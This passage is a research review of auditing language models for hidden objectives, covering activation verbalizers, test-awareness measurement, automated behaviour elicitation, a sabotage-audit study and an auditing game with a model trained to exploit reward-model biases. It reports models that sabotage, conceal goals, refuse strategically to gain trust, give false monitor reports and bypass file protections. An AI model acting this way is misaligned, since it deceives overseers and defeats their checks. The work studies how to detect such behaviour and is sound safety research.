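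Training did remove material that didn't help the reconstructor. In another run, every warm-start explanation ended with a sentence demanding the destruction of Carthage. The sentence disappeared within 100 training steps, presumably because it took up space and was the same for every activation. This would not lead training to remove a false statement that varies with the passage.

These NLAs were small, trained on 20,000 documents, and much less accurate than the one for Opus 4.6, so the percentages are weak evidence about Anthropic's own tools. The more general result is that an NLA can reconstruct activations better without making more true claims. The comparison with Opus 4.6 also suggests this, since its NLA had a lower FVE than the ordinary Qwen one (0.61 against 0.70) but a far higher share of true claims, although FVEs from different models are not strictly comparable. If the result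 holds for large models, much of an explanation's accuracy may come from the warm start, and therefore from another model's reading of the text.

### Claims about what the model is thinking

All of these measurements concern claims about the input. Claims about the target's thinking, such as that the target suspects it is being tested, matter more to an agent looking for a hidden goal, but there is no text to check them against. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested these claims indirectly, by changing things that ought to affect whether Opus 4.6 suspected a test and looking for matching changes in the explanations.

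For each transcript, they read explanations at 50 random tokens of the model's response. If a grading model found a reference to testing in any of the 50, the transcript counted as aware. They compared three kinds of change:

- **Tests and real use.** The share of aware transcripts exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never voiced any suspicion. Among ordinary coding sessions the share was 4% (2 of 50), and both of those sessions were about designing evaluations.
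- **More realistic prompts.** Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more like real requests. The share fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences were within noise.
- **Steering.** Adding a vector associated with being tested raised the share on all six evaluations where the researchers tried it, and subtracting the vector lowered it.

On SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, Anthropic puts the share at 26%, compared with less than 1% for real conversations on Claude.ai.

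The results are all in the direction we would expect if the model really suspected it was being tested. We would also expect the first two if the verbalizer recovered the subject of the prompt from the activation and drew its own conclusion, because any language model trained on enough text can recognize a benchmark question. Steering is a better control because the prompt stays the same. It shows that the verbalizer responds to the added vector, but the unsteered model may represent its situation differently.

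The percentages don't measure how strongly the model believes anything. With 50 readings per transcript, a false alarm on one reading in a thousand would mark about 5% of transcripts as aware. The explanations can also miss suspicion. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, they showed less awareness than the model's own written reasoning. The 50 tokens mostly missed the short passage where the model voiced its suspicion, and even the explanations of tokens next to that passage did not reflect it.

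### What the input already gives away

Researchers disagree more widely about whether a verbalizer simply works out the answer from the prompt. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) defines information as privileged if it is available from the model's internals but not from its input or from prompting it. A verbalizer that supplies only unprivileged information is of little use, because the agent could have read the input or prompted the model instead.

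Li and colleagues' first experiment used a benchmark from earlier work on verbalizers. The target reads a text that mentions, for example, the United States, and the verbalizer has to name the country's currency from the target's activations. For comparison, they gave the same questions to a language model that saw the text but not the activations. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, this baseline averaged 64% over six kinds of question, the same as a verbalizer trained on LatentQA. The untrained Patchscopes method averaged 38%. With Ministral 8B, another small model, the baseline scored 68% and the trained verbalizer 61%.

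They then trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from the activations. An ordinary language model that answered from these imperfect reconstructions also averaged about 64%. An oracle could therefore be recovering the text internally and then answering from general knowledge.

Neither experiment proves that it does. To find out, Li and colleagues created PersonaQA, a set of invented people with a country, a favourite food, a favourite sport and so on. They trained the target on biographies of these people and left the oracle ignorant of them, so a correct answer ought to come from the activations. The dataset has three versions:

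1. In the basic version, a person's name hints at the other facts. The oracle named the right country 72% of the time, but a good guesser could do well here too, and a model without activations scored 36%.
2. In the shuffled version, the names no longer hint at anything. The oracle's accuracy fell to between 0% and 8%, depending on the question. Its answers matched the original, unshuffled facts better than the facts the target had learned.
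3. In the fantasy version, the names, countries and foods are all made up. The oracle scored zero on every question.

The researchers also reversed the arrangement, training the oracle but not the target on the fantasy facts. The oracle still gave answers that matched those facts 12% to 45% of the time, though it should have failed completely if it only read activations. Guessing among a short list of possible answers may account for some of that, but only the oracle had learned that list.

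The shuffled results are the most worrying for an agent because they show an oracle replacing the target's beliefs with more conventional ones. An oracle could miss a hidden goal in the same way, since a hidden goal is by definition something a reader would not expect from the input. The zeros in the fantasy version are harder to interpret. Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on activations from a target that had learned a larger fantasy dataset, and the classifier identified the facts only 18% to 38% of the time. The facts may have been hard to find in those activations by any method, so the oracle may not be the only cause of the zeros.

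Research on whether models can report their own internal states has the same problem. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-examined experiments in which a model learns to predict labels computed from its own activations. Simple classifiers given only the input embeddings predicted the labels as well as the model did. When the researchers used labels unrelated to the input's meaning, the model's accuracy fell almost to the level it would reach by always choosing the more common label.

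Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that they expect a language model with the full input to do well on most of their quantitative evaluations, and they use those evaluations only to compare one NLA with another. They also accept that a verbalizer could infer things the activation does not encode, but argue that an NLA has less opportunity to do so than a model that reads the whole conversation, because it receives a single activation. Li and colleagues' results give this some support. Reconstructing the text from one token's activation, instead of a whole layer's, cut the average accuracy of the answers from about 64% to about 31% at best.

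The strongest evidence that an NLA's explanations draw on more than the input text comes from a Claude 3.5 Haiku model that Anthropic trained to exploit reward-model errors. The explanations mentioned reward-model biases even on plain prompts such as "What is your hidden goal?", where nothing in the input pointed to them. In a full audit, the explanations also helped agents find the hidden objective.

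However, this NLA began as a copy of the model it was explaining, so it had inherited everything that model had learned about reward-model biases. Li and colleagues found that verbalizers do well when they share the target's knowledge, so the explanations could have come partly from the verbalizer's own weights. An NLA trained at a later layer of the same model counts against this, because it named specific biases but did not refer to reward models, which shows that the choice of activation mattered. A direct test would be to run the first NLA on activations from an ordinary Claude 3.5 Haiku. If it still wrote about reward-model biases, the idea would be coming from the verbalizer.

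Li and colleagues propose a similar test for verbalizers in general. It uses questions that the target and the verbalizer would answer differently, and checks whether the verbalizer changes its answer when it receives the target's activations. The easiest safeguard for an agent is to show the input to a separate language model and have it guess what the target's activations represent. If the guess matches the verbalizer's account, the agent can't count that account as evidence about the target's internals.

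### Verbalizers as monitors

Demand for tools that translate activations into text is growing despite their faults, because models' written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of what they do. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey's team at Anthropic has moved away from trying to explain networks completely and towards work that can improve safety within 6 to 18 months, including monitoring misaligned behaviour that a model does not put into words. The team has found that translating activations into text is tractable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on these tools in production, but does not yet consider them reliable enough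 to be a primary line of defence.

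## Turning a hypothesis into a behavioural test

An agent can form a hypothesis by reading a target model's internals, for example that the target represents reward-model biases while it writes recipes. If the target acts on that representation, its behaviour should differ observably. The agent therefore has to make a prediction that could fail, specifying which prompts will produce the behaviour, which similar prompts won't, and how much more often the behaviour will appear than in a model without the supposed cause.

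A prediction can fail because the reading was wrong, because the target represents the biases without acting on them, or because the agent never tried a prompt that triggers the behaviour. Much of the work described here concerns finding prompts because of this last possibility.

### Training a model to find the prompt

Transluce, a non-profit research lab, trains models to write prompts that make a target behave in a specified way. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, begin with the case where the behaviour is an exact string $y$. The investigator $p_\theta$ writes a prompt $x$, and the target $p_m$ assigns some probability to continuing with $y$. Training maximises

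$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log p_m(y \mid x)\right] + \beta_1 H(p_\theta) - \beta_2 H(p_\theta, p_m)$$

The left-hand term rewards prompts that make $y$ likely. The entropy $H(p_\theta)$ is high when the investigator writes many different prompts for the same string. The cross-entropy $H(p_\theta, p_m)$ is high when the target assigns the prompts low probability, so subtracting it discourages gibberish.

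Training has three stages:

1. The researchers run the target on ordinary prompts and record its responses. The investigator then learns to predict each prompt from its response.
2. The investigator writes several prompts for a new string, and further training favours the ones that make the string more likely.
3. The researchers repeat the second stage, but penalise prompts that earlier rounds would have written.

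Without that penalty, the investigator tends to settle on one trick, such as telling the target to repeat the string. In later rounds, it found other approaches, like opening with a topic or summary that leads naturally to the string.

Requiring an exact string is too strict for most hypotheses about behaviour. In a second version, a rubric describes the behaviour and a judge model decides whether a response fits the rubric. The investigator first writes a response that the judge would accept, then looks for a prompt that produces that response.

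Li and colleagues tested this version on 3,600 common misconceptions, with Llama-3.1 8B as the target. For 85% of the misconceptions, at least one of the investigator's 25 prompts led the target to support the false claim. The figure was 81% for 3,804 descriptions of disordered behaviour from a psychiatric manual. However, an investigator that had completed only the first stage reached 82% and 76%, so the later stages added little to these scores.

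The judge was the same model as the target, and some of its verdicts are debatable. For example, to test the misconception that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires, the investigator wrote its prompt as a first-person vampire story, which the target continued. The judge counted this as a hallucination, although the target may only have been continuing the fiction.

These percentages also measure how often a determined search succeeds, not how often the target behaves this way in ordinary use. An agent that uses such a search to confirm its hypothesis should run the same search on a model that lacks the supposed cause. If 25 attempts can get almost any model to put chocolate in an omelette, success with the target is weak evidence for the hypothesis.

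### Behaviours too rare to reward

Training an investigator is harder when the behaviour is rare. If the behaviour appears in one response in 10,000, a sample of 25 responses has a 99.75% chance of containing no examples. Even a prompt that makes the behaviour ten times more likely will usually get zero reward, just like a useless prompt.

*Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk about Transluce's research, describes a way to get a smoother reward. A separate proposal model $q$ writes responses, and the researchers use them to calculate a lower bound on the target's tendency to show the behaviour. The standard bound of this kind is

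$$\log \Pr(\text{behaviour} \mid x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim q}\left[\log p_m(y \mid x) - \log q(y) + \log s(y)\right]$$

where $s(y)$ is the probability that response $y$ counts as the behaviour. The right-hand side rises as a prompt makes the proposed responses more likely, even if the target never produces one during training. A low value doesn't show that the behaviour is rare, because the proposal model may have written responses unlike the ones the target would give.

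Transluce calls its version the propensity bound, or PRBO. According to 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, the lab used it in work on training agents to write realistic prompts that elicit specified behaviours in open models from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. In preliminary work, the researchers then varied features of the resulting scenarios to see which ones the behaviour depended on. This second step is more useful to an agent with a hypothesis, because it can show, for example, that chocolate appears only in recipes.

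By July 2026, Transluce could run such searches on a large scale. *WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026) catalogued more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour in six open models. One search method used the target model's internals to evolve prompts towards a behaviour, and the other generated and tested large numbers of prompts without using the internals. The researchers then sampled many responses to each prompt pattern. Some behaviours appeared in 1% of responses and others in nearly all of them.

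Automated search also exploits gaps in the rubric. An early judge for advice about self-harm counted a suggestion to put ice on the skin as such advice. The researchers labelled the search results by hand and had a language model revise each rubric until the judge's labels consistently matched theirs. An agent that writes both the prompts and the rubric for its own hypothesis lacks this check against human labels.

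### Building a test for a named behaviour

Anthropic's evaluation agent is given a written description of a behaviour and must measure how often a model shows it. It designs the test, writes and runs the code, and analyses the results. To check whether these tests work, Anthropic's researchers made ten models with known quirks by giving each a system prompt, such as an instruction to defer excessively to the user. The quirky model should score higher on a good test than the same model without the instruction.

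Anthropic reports that the agent's tests distinguished the two in 88% of runs, or 44 out of 50, with five runs for each of the ten models. VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment* lists the quirks that caused trouble: self-promotion, deliberately poor research, and writing code that only passes the expected tests. The agent's plans often had too many metrics, samples that were too small, and unrealistic prompts.

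Small samples are a serious problem for rare behaviours. If a behaviour occurs with probability $p$ in each conversation, the chance of missing it in $n$ independent conversations is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If a behaviour occurs independently in each conversation with probability $p = 0.01$, an agent that samples $n = 50$ conversations has a 61% chance of never seeing it. The agent would need about 300 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, and many more to estimate its rate.

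*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025), a later Anthropic tool, does the same job. It turns a description of a behaviour into many scenarios, plays each one out with the target, and has a judge score the behaviour from 1 to 10. Its main metric is the share of conversations that score at least 7. With 50 conversations per model, Bloom distinguished nine of the same ten quirks from the baseline.

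It failed on self-promotion because there was no difference to detect. In the transcripts, the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the one instructed to do so. The evaluation agent may have struggled with self-promotion for the same reason, in which case the agent wasn't at fault.

The model that runs the conversations also matters. One quirk made the target increasingly peppy during a conversation. The gap between the quirky model and its baseline was about six points when other models ran the same scenarios, but only one point when GPT-5 did. An agent that used GPT-5 for this test could easily have rejected a correct hypothesis. Gupta and colleagues found the judge more dependable. Scores from the best judge, Claude Opus 4.1, had a rank correlation of 0.86 with human scores on 40 transcripts.

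All of these comparisons needed a copy of the model without the quirk. An agent investigating an ordinary model has no such copy and would have to compare it with an earlier checkpoint or a different model, which may differ in other ways too.

### Many conversations at once

Sometimes an agent has no particular behaviour to test for. Anthropic's red-teaming agent, built for its assessment of Claude 4, handles this case by holding hundreds of conversations in parallel. Each starts from a seed instruction, a short idea for a situation that might provoke bad behaviour. In tests on the ten quirky models, the agent made two attempts at each of 255 seeds and kept the 60 most concerning conversations. It found seven of the ten behaviours, but a person had to read the transcripts to recognise them.

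The agent sometimes uncovered the quirk by using the target's system instructions. It could not do that with a goal that came from training, so its result of seven out of ten may overstate how well it would do on such goals.

Anthropic's *Petri*, released in October 2025, made this kind of audit available to other researchers. An auditor model reads a seed instruction and plays the user. It can invent tools and their results, write the start of the target's reply, or roll the conversation back and try something else. A judge model then scores the transcript on a list of traits, such as deception. Anthropic has used Petri in its assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. In May 2026 it handed development to Meridian Labs, an independent non-profit (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*).

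Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes a run with 181 seeds, two auditor models and three judges, which gives 362 transcripts and 1,086 scores for each target. The scores are mainly useful for comparing models. The same target would probably get a higher deception score if half the seeds gave it a chance to deceive someone than if a tenth did.

In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) rated three coding models from 1 to 10 on how far each exceeded what the user had asked for. Changing the scenario moved a model's average score by up to 0.67 points, while the models differed by at most 0.43 points within any scenario.

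### Scenarios that look like tests

A target that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would, so a clean result could be misleading. Petri 2.0 has a classifier that checks each of the auditor's moves and requests a rewrite if one looks implausible. Anthropic's researchers also added more background to the seeds. Together, the changes cut the rate at which Claude models said they were being tested by a median of 47%. The researchers don't have evidence of how much the changes reduced suspicion that the models didn't state.

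Realism also made the scores harder to interpret. Several targets took fewer unrequested actions in the new scenarios, but from the transcripts, some appeared to have missed the opportunity, which now came later and among more mundane material. An agent that saw only the lower scores might have concluded that the targets were better behaved.

Lim and Neo take a real coding session, cut it partway through, and have the auditor continue from there. A judge compared transcripts with real sessions and chose the more realistic of each pair. It chose the continued sessions 42% of the time, almost the same as the 43% for the real sessions they came from. It chose Petri scenarios written from scratch 29% of the time. The method needs recordings of real use, and Lim and Neo tested it only on coding.

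### Three saboteurs and two benign models

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran the clearest test of a breadth-first audit in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*. They made five models from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had extra knowledge of Anthropic's internal work. Two were benign. The other three had learned to sabotage Anthropic, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, but mostly behaved normally elsewhere.

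To train the saboteurs, the researchers instructed a model to sabotage tasks taken from real internal use and recorded what it did. They then deleted the instructions and the model's private planning, and trained on the rest. For one saboteur, the instructions were to do as much damage as possible; for the other two, they were to introduce subtle flaws, though those two sometimes sabotaged openly too. The researchers did not train any of the saboteurs to hide from an audit.

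Anthropic's internal version of Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seed instructions. Its summary report and average scores were enough to identify only the most destructive saboteur. Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits, then went through the reports and the highest-scoring transcripts without knowing which model was which. He identified all five models correctly within two hours, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the benign models.

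The agent had already found the evidence that Bowman used. Its summaries and scores for individual transcripts nearly always flagged the sabotage correctly, but the overall report left these findings out. The average scores didn't reveal them either, because all five models, including the benign ones, misbehaved erratically in many transcripts.

An invented example shows how an average can hide a clear finding. Suppose a model has 2,100 transcripts with an average misalignment score of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Ten of them now show blatant sabotage and score 1.0 instead of 0.10. The average rises by

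$$\frac{10 \times (1.0 - 0.10)}{2100} \approx 0.004$$

The standard error of the average is $0.2/\sqrt{2100}$, also about 0.004, so the rise looks like noise. But sorting the transcripts by score would put the ten near the top.

Sorting alone would not have been enough, because the benign models had alarming transcripts too. In one, a model acting as a monitor gave a clearly false report. Bowman had to judge whether each model's worst transcripts formed a pattern, and he found no further clear cases for the benign models. A better agent might do this itself if it were instructed to reread the worst transcripts in full before writing its report, but the study did not try that.

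Treutlein and colleagues point out that the automated report would have been enough if the comparison had been with the production version of Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaves much less. The audit was easier in other ways, because the saboteurs sometimes stated their intentions in their private reasoning and also sabotaged some coding work unrelated to Anthropic. A model that only worked slightly below its ability would leave no incriminating transcript, so an auditor would have to compare its average performance across many tasks, which Anthropic's agents have not yet done effectively.

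### One behaviour, several objectives

A behaviour that an agent can reproduce at will may still not be driven by a goal. Chowdhury and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4-Flash replied in Russian to an English question about an overcrowded lifeboat, and they don't know why. Anthropic traced similar replies from Claude Opus 4.6 to faulty training data.

When two goals are both plausible, a test helps only if they predict different results. For hypotheses $H_1$ and $H_2$ and a result $D$,

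$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid D)}{P(H_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(D \mid H_1)}{P(D \mid H_2)} \times \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)}$$

Suppose $H_1$ is that the target likes chocolate, and $H_2$ is that it wants a high score from reward models. If both predict chocolate in 90% of recipes, the likelihood ratio is 1, and a thousand more recipes would not favour either hypothesis. If $H_1$ predicts chocolate in 60% of gift suggestions and $H_2$ in only 2%, a single suggestion of chocolate multiplies the odds of $H_1$ over $H_2$ by 30. More conversations therefore help only if the hypotheses predict different behaviour in them.

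One of the saboteurs behaved as a loyal model would, which hid its goal. When an employee without the authority to do so ordered it to release another model outside the company, it checked the rules and refused. In its private reasoning, it referred to a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic and considered that refusing might earn it more trust and autonomy if the situation was a test. An auditor who saw only the refusal would have counted it in the model's favour.

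A well-chosen change to the scenario can still eliminate some explanations. In one of Lim and Neo's scenarios, a coding model has to edit a file that turns out to be read-only. A model that unlocks the file may be ignoring a restriction, or it may have taken the lock for a glitch. The researchers added a rule to the project's standing instructions that explicitly prohibited bypassing file protections. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro then stopped unlocking the file entirely, which suggests that they had not understood the lock as a prohibition. Kimi K3 sometimes still unlocked it, so a missing rule cannot explain all of its behaviour. It may have put finishing the task ahead of the rule or lost track of an instruction it had read earlier, and the test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

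## Searching for a hidden objective

Researchers can measure how often an agent finds a hidden objective only if they already know what the objective is. They have most closely studied the version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that adds chocolate to omelettes. Teams of people audited it first, and agents did so later. In most of these audits, success depended on whether the auditor could search the model's training data.

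### A model with a secret

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how Anthropic trained the model in two stages. The first stage used documents about an invented academic paper, *Persistent Systematic Biases in RLHF Reward Models*, supposedly from a research group at the University of Oxford. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a kind of training that uses reward models.) The invented paper lists the 52 biases. Some are harmless, like adding chocolate to recipes, but others could hurt users, like avoiding telling them to see a doctor. In the second stage, Anthropic trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and held back the other five for testing.

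Without more training, this model would have been easy to audit, because Anthropic's researchers found that it readily admitted to seeking a high score. They therefore also trained it never to give this as a reason for its behaviour, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise such admissions. This gives a model that seeks a high score a reason to hide that aim. When an auditor asks why it put chocolate in a sushi recipe, it answers vaguely that chocolate adds depth of flavour.

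Researchers outside Anthropic can study a similar model. *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession* mentions an open replication by Sheshadri and colleagues (2025), who used Llama 3.3 70B and released the weights and training data.

### Four human teams

The researchers who trained the model gave it to four other teams without revealing the training method. Three of the teams also received a representative sample of the training data. After exploring the model freely, each team was told one of its 52 behaviours and had to explain the root cause of that behaviour and list everything else the model did for the same reason. A correct answer attributed the behaviours to reward-model biases and identified all 52.

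The three teams with training data succeeded, and the one without it failed. The successful teams' breakthrough was finding the small set of documents about reward-model biases. They could then copy the list of biases from the documents or ask the model for everything it knew about the subject. A complete list therefore shows that a team had found the documents, but not that it had seen the model exhibit all 52 biases.

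Four teams are too few to show that the missing data caused the failure, and Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance. The game was also easier in one respect than auditing a real misaligned model, which may have no small set of documents that explains what is wrong with it.

The teams got some hints from the model itself. It rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10. One tactic was to start a private note for the model, ending with "I should remember not to mention", and let it continue. Sometimes the model then mentioned reward models. Many models would probably supply a secret after an opening that presupposes one, but this model supplied the right one. Anthropic's researchers also had the model write both sides of a conversation. It was much less guarded when it played the user, and in one transcript it asked directly about the reason for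 its own behaviour. The researchers had trained it to keep the secret only when it played the assistant.

The fastest success took one researcher 90 minutes. The researcher gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and examined the SAE features that became active. One of them fired on training documents about reward-model biases.

Anthropic's researchers found the documents just as easily by using the same sentence as a query in a semantic search, which ranks training documents by how close their meaning is to the query. The sentence and the documents are both about unwanted behaviour in AI systems, so the match need not have involved anything the model was hiding, although at first it seemed to reveal a secret. The SAE did better than semantic search when the starting point was a strange recipe for a chocolate omelette. A semantic search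 for the omelette returns more recipes, but the features active while the model wrote the recipe included the ones about reward-model biases.

### The investigator agent

In July 2025 Anthropic gave the same model to an investigator agent, a language model that could chat with the target, analyse its training data and use interpretability tools. In one of Anthropic's examples, the agent tested a suspicion it had formed using the interpretability tools. It asked the target for travel advice about Switzerland, and the target suggested packing bottled water, which the agent took as confirmation.

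This was a better check than asking the target about water, because nothing in the question prompted the answer. But one reply doesn't show how often the target does this. The agent had also found only one of the habits, and had not found a reason for it.

The agent took much longer to find the reason behind the target's habits than to find the habits themselves. Anthropic released the log of a 781-turn run that it marks as a success. In this run the agent had no SAE. It could chat with the target under different system prompts, write the start of the target's replies, and prompt the target with raw text outside the chat format. It could also search the training data by exact words or by meaning, and save notes to a file.

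The agent's opening notes show that it already knew the target had intentional alignment issues, that the target's training included reinforcement learning against a reward model, and that there was a root cause to find. An auditor of an ordinary model would not know whether there was anything to find.

The agent's explanation changed as follows:

1. **Turn 30.** After some ordinary conversations, the agent suspected a commercial bias that came from training with the reward model.
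2. **Turn 126.** A search of the training data returned more than 175 matches for bias patterns and led to the invented Oxford study. By turn 132 the agent had concluded that the behaviours came from training on fictional research.
3. **Turn 738.** The agent noticed odd behaviours in answers about beekeeping, sewing and coin collecting, and reasoned that no study of reward models could have produced them.
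4. **Turn 779.** It concluded, with 95% confidence, that the cause was a large body of coordinated, fabricated content covering almost all areas of human knowledge.

The agent was closer to the truth at turn 132 than at turn 779. A chatbot with a habit of adding atomic numbers will add them to an answer about beekeeping even if no study mentioned bees, so their appearance there doesn't support the wider explanation. The agent also noted that system prompts could suppress all the behaviours, but a model that follows instructions will drop almost any habit on request. Finally, it noted that the target produced imitation social media posts when it received raw text, which is unremarkable because language models learn from web pages.

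The final report lists 139 behaviours, although the target had learned about only 52 biases. Some entries are repeats, with bottled water appearing twice and population statistics four times. Others are ordinary mistakes, such as an invented sewing stitch, or are not behaviours, such as the observation that system prompts suppress the behaviours. The agent also counted the target's belief that the year was 2025 as confusion, though that belief was probably correct.

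Even so, the report contains many real findings, including the chocolate, the bottled water and the reluctance to recommend doctors. It presumably won because it names the fictional studies of reward-model bias. But the agent doesn't attribute any of the 139 behaviours to an objective of getting high scores.

### From 13% to 42%

The investigator agent won the game in 13% of single runs under conditions that Anthropic considers realistic. It tended to fixate on its early hypotheses. It also had more trouble than people do keeping track of a long investigation.

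Anthropic addressed this by running many agents in parallel and having an outer-loop agent combine their findings. Each run starts afresh, so a poor early guess in one does not affect the others. This raised the success rate to 42%.

If each run had an independent 13% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be 43% for four runs and 75% for ten. An auditor who could always recognise a correct report would need only about four independent runs to match the pooled result. If the pool was much larger than that, some correct reports probably went unrecognised, or the runs tended to fail together. Both are plausible. The runs all use the same language model, so many of them may start with the same wrong guess. Since 87% of single runs fail, a wrong answer shared by several agents could easily win a simple vote.

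Both percentages may also overstate how well the agent would do on other targets, because Anthropic used this game to develop the agent as well as to test it. The researchers took precautions against overfitting the agent to this model, but they acknowledge that the results may not be representative. A win rate also doesn't measure how often the agent would report a hidden objective in a model that has none. The sabotage audit by Treutlein and colleagues included two benign models, and a similar control would be useful here too.

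### What the autoencoder had seen

Anthropic found that interpretability tools and semantic search were key to winning the 2025 game. How much interpretability helped depended heavily on the SAE's training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the target, which included the documents about the Oxford paper, but failed with one trained on a corpus without those documents.

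An SAE has a limited dictionary, so it learns features for patterns that recur in its training text. It would likely learn a feature for reward-model biases if thousands of passages discussed them. But such a feature would barely improve reconstruction if the text rarely mentioned these biases, even though the target model has learned about them in detail.

So the early successes may have come less from understanding the target model's internals than from finding suspicious documents indirectly. This matters for a real audit, where such documents might be very rare, or might not exist if the model had worked out its objective by combining hints from many harmless ones.

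### The audit with natural language autoencoders

In May 2026 Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game with an SAE and a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which describes activations in words and often invents details. They trained both on generic data that did not include the documents about the Oxford paper. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6, running in Claude Code, as the auditor because it had no knowledge of the paper that describes the game and so could not recite the answer.

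The agent had to identify the root cause and as many of the resulting behaviours as it could. The researchers varied whether it could search the training data and which interpretability tools it had, but it could talk to the target in every condition. The percentages in the table come from Anthropic's summary of the work.

| Training data the agent could search | Without the NLA | With the NLA |
|---|---|---|
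| None | Under 3% | 12% to 15% |
| Pretraining data only | Better than with all the data | No gain |
| All training data | Worse than with pretraining data only | Some gain |

The SAE did not reliably help in any of these conditions. Agents that used it found features for individual biases, such as one for chocolate in recipes, but none for reward-model bias, the idea that connects them.

In a typical successful run without training data, the agent got the target to put chocolate in a recipe and then ran the NLA on the tokens of the reply. Some of its explanations, most often at the marker that opens the assistant's turn, described the behaviour as an example of "known reward model biases" or similar. The NLA did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that agents found. It mainly helped them see that a behaviour they had already found was connected to reward models.

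Surprisingly, agents did worse when they could search more of the training data. The documents about the Oxford paper were in the pretraining data. Agents that could search only that data often tried a query like "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. Agents that could also search the later training data mostly searched there, apparently because they expected misalignment to come from the later stages of training. That expectation is reasonable for most models, but here it led them to search the wrong data.

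The quick success with pretraining data was also partly due to a good guess. Sonnet 4.6 did not know about this game, but exploiting reward models is one of the best-known ways training goes wrong. An agent looking for an objective that nobody had written about would not know which words to search for.

### How much help the auditors had

An agent that wins 12% to 15% of the time still fails in most runs. If runs are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, the number needed for a 95% chance of at least one correct report is

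$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}$$

which gives 24 runs at 12% and 19 runs at 15%. Without the NLA, at a success rate below 3%, it would take at least 99. In the game, a grader who knows the answer can then pick out the correct reports. An auditor without the answer would have about 20 wrong reports to read along with the three or so correct ones.

These rates are similar to the 13% from 2025, but the two games are not comparable because the auditor models, the software around them, and the grading all differed.

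The researchers' knowledge of the answer also influenced how they built the NLA. They trained it on a layer just before the middle of the target model, where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. For their other Claude models, they had used a layer two-thirds of the way through. An NLA trained at that depth in this target did not reveal the connection to reward models. An auditor who did not know what to look for might well have chosen the later layer, and would have needed to train NLAs at several layers to get the same result.

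On nine test prompts, mentions of reward-model bias generally increased as the NLA's training went on, and some explanations named the Oxford study. Mentions also spiked about halfway through training, and the researchers cannot explain why. The spike may be noise, but if it isn't, an auditor could miss a concept by stopping the NLA's training at the wrong time.

Claude Opus 4.6 graded the agents' reports. The researchers had found that the 2025 grader gave too little credit to evidence from the model's internals, so they added a clause to the rubric to reward it. Two of them graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the rubric until the grader agreed with them. The added clause seems fair, since an agent without access to the training data can hardly cite training documents. But it probably helped agents with an NLA the most, and because the rubric was adjusted to fit those 22 reports, agreement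 on them is weak evidence that the grader is accurate on new ones.

### Knowing about reward and seeking it

To win the 2026 game, a report had to establish that the target had learned about its reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon. It could do this by naming the Oxford study, presenting training data that describes the biases, or showing that the target internally represents its own behaviour as reward-model bias.

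All of these are evidence of what the target has learned, but they don't show that it adds chocolate in order to get a high score. Similarly, people can know that psychologists associate nail-biting with anxiety and bite their nails without trying to appear anxious.

The human game had a similar gap. Teams had to explain that the model had learned to exploit reward-model errors, but a model can learn to do this without having an objective, if training has rewarded the behaviour often enough. The case for an objective rests on other experiments, in which Anthropic's researchers showed that the model also exploited biases they had not trained it to exploit. An agent could win without running any such experiment.

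The gap is wider for evidence from the NLA, which had inherited the target's knowledge of the Oxford paper. Suppose the NLA receives an activation from a chocolate omelette recipe and writes that this is a known reward-model bias. The target may have been using that idea as it wrote the recipe, or the activation may have contained only the chocolate and the omelette, and the NLA made the connection itself. Either way, the idea came from the target's training, so the explanation is good evidence that the target knows about the biases. But the explanation would reveal something about why the target added the chocolate only if the target was using the idea.

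At least three explanations of the target's behaviour fit a winning report. The target might have separate habits and also happen to know that a study describes them. It might have come to see itself as the kind of chatbot that such reward models produce, and act accordingly. Or it might want a high score. They predict different results in other experiments:

| Experiment | Habits plus knowledge | Imitation of a type | Pursuit of a high score |
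|---|---|---|---|
| Does the target link its chocolate habit to reward models? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does it exploit the five biases left out of training? | No | Probably | Yes |
| Does it exploit a bias it has only just read about? | No | Perhaps | Yes |
| Does it stop adding chocolate if it reads that reward models now penalise it? | No | Perhaps | Yes |

A report can win with evidence for only the top row, where all three explanations predict the same answer. The results on untrained biases are strong evidence against the separate-habits explanation. They are weaker evidence against imitation, because a chatbot that imitates the products of biased reward models would also show the untrained biases.

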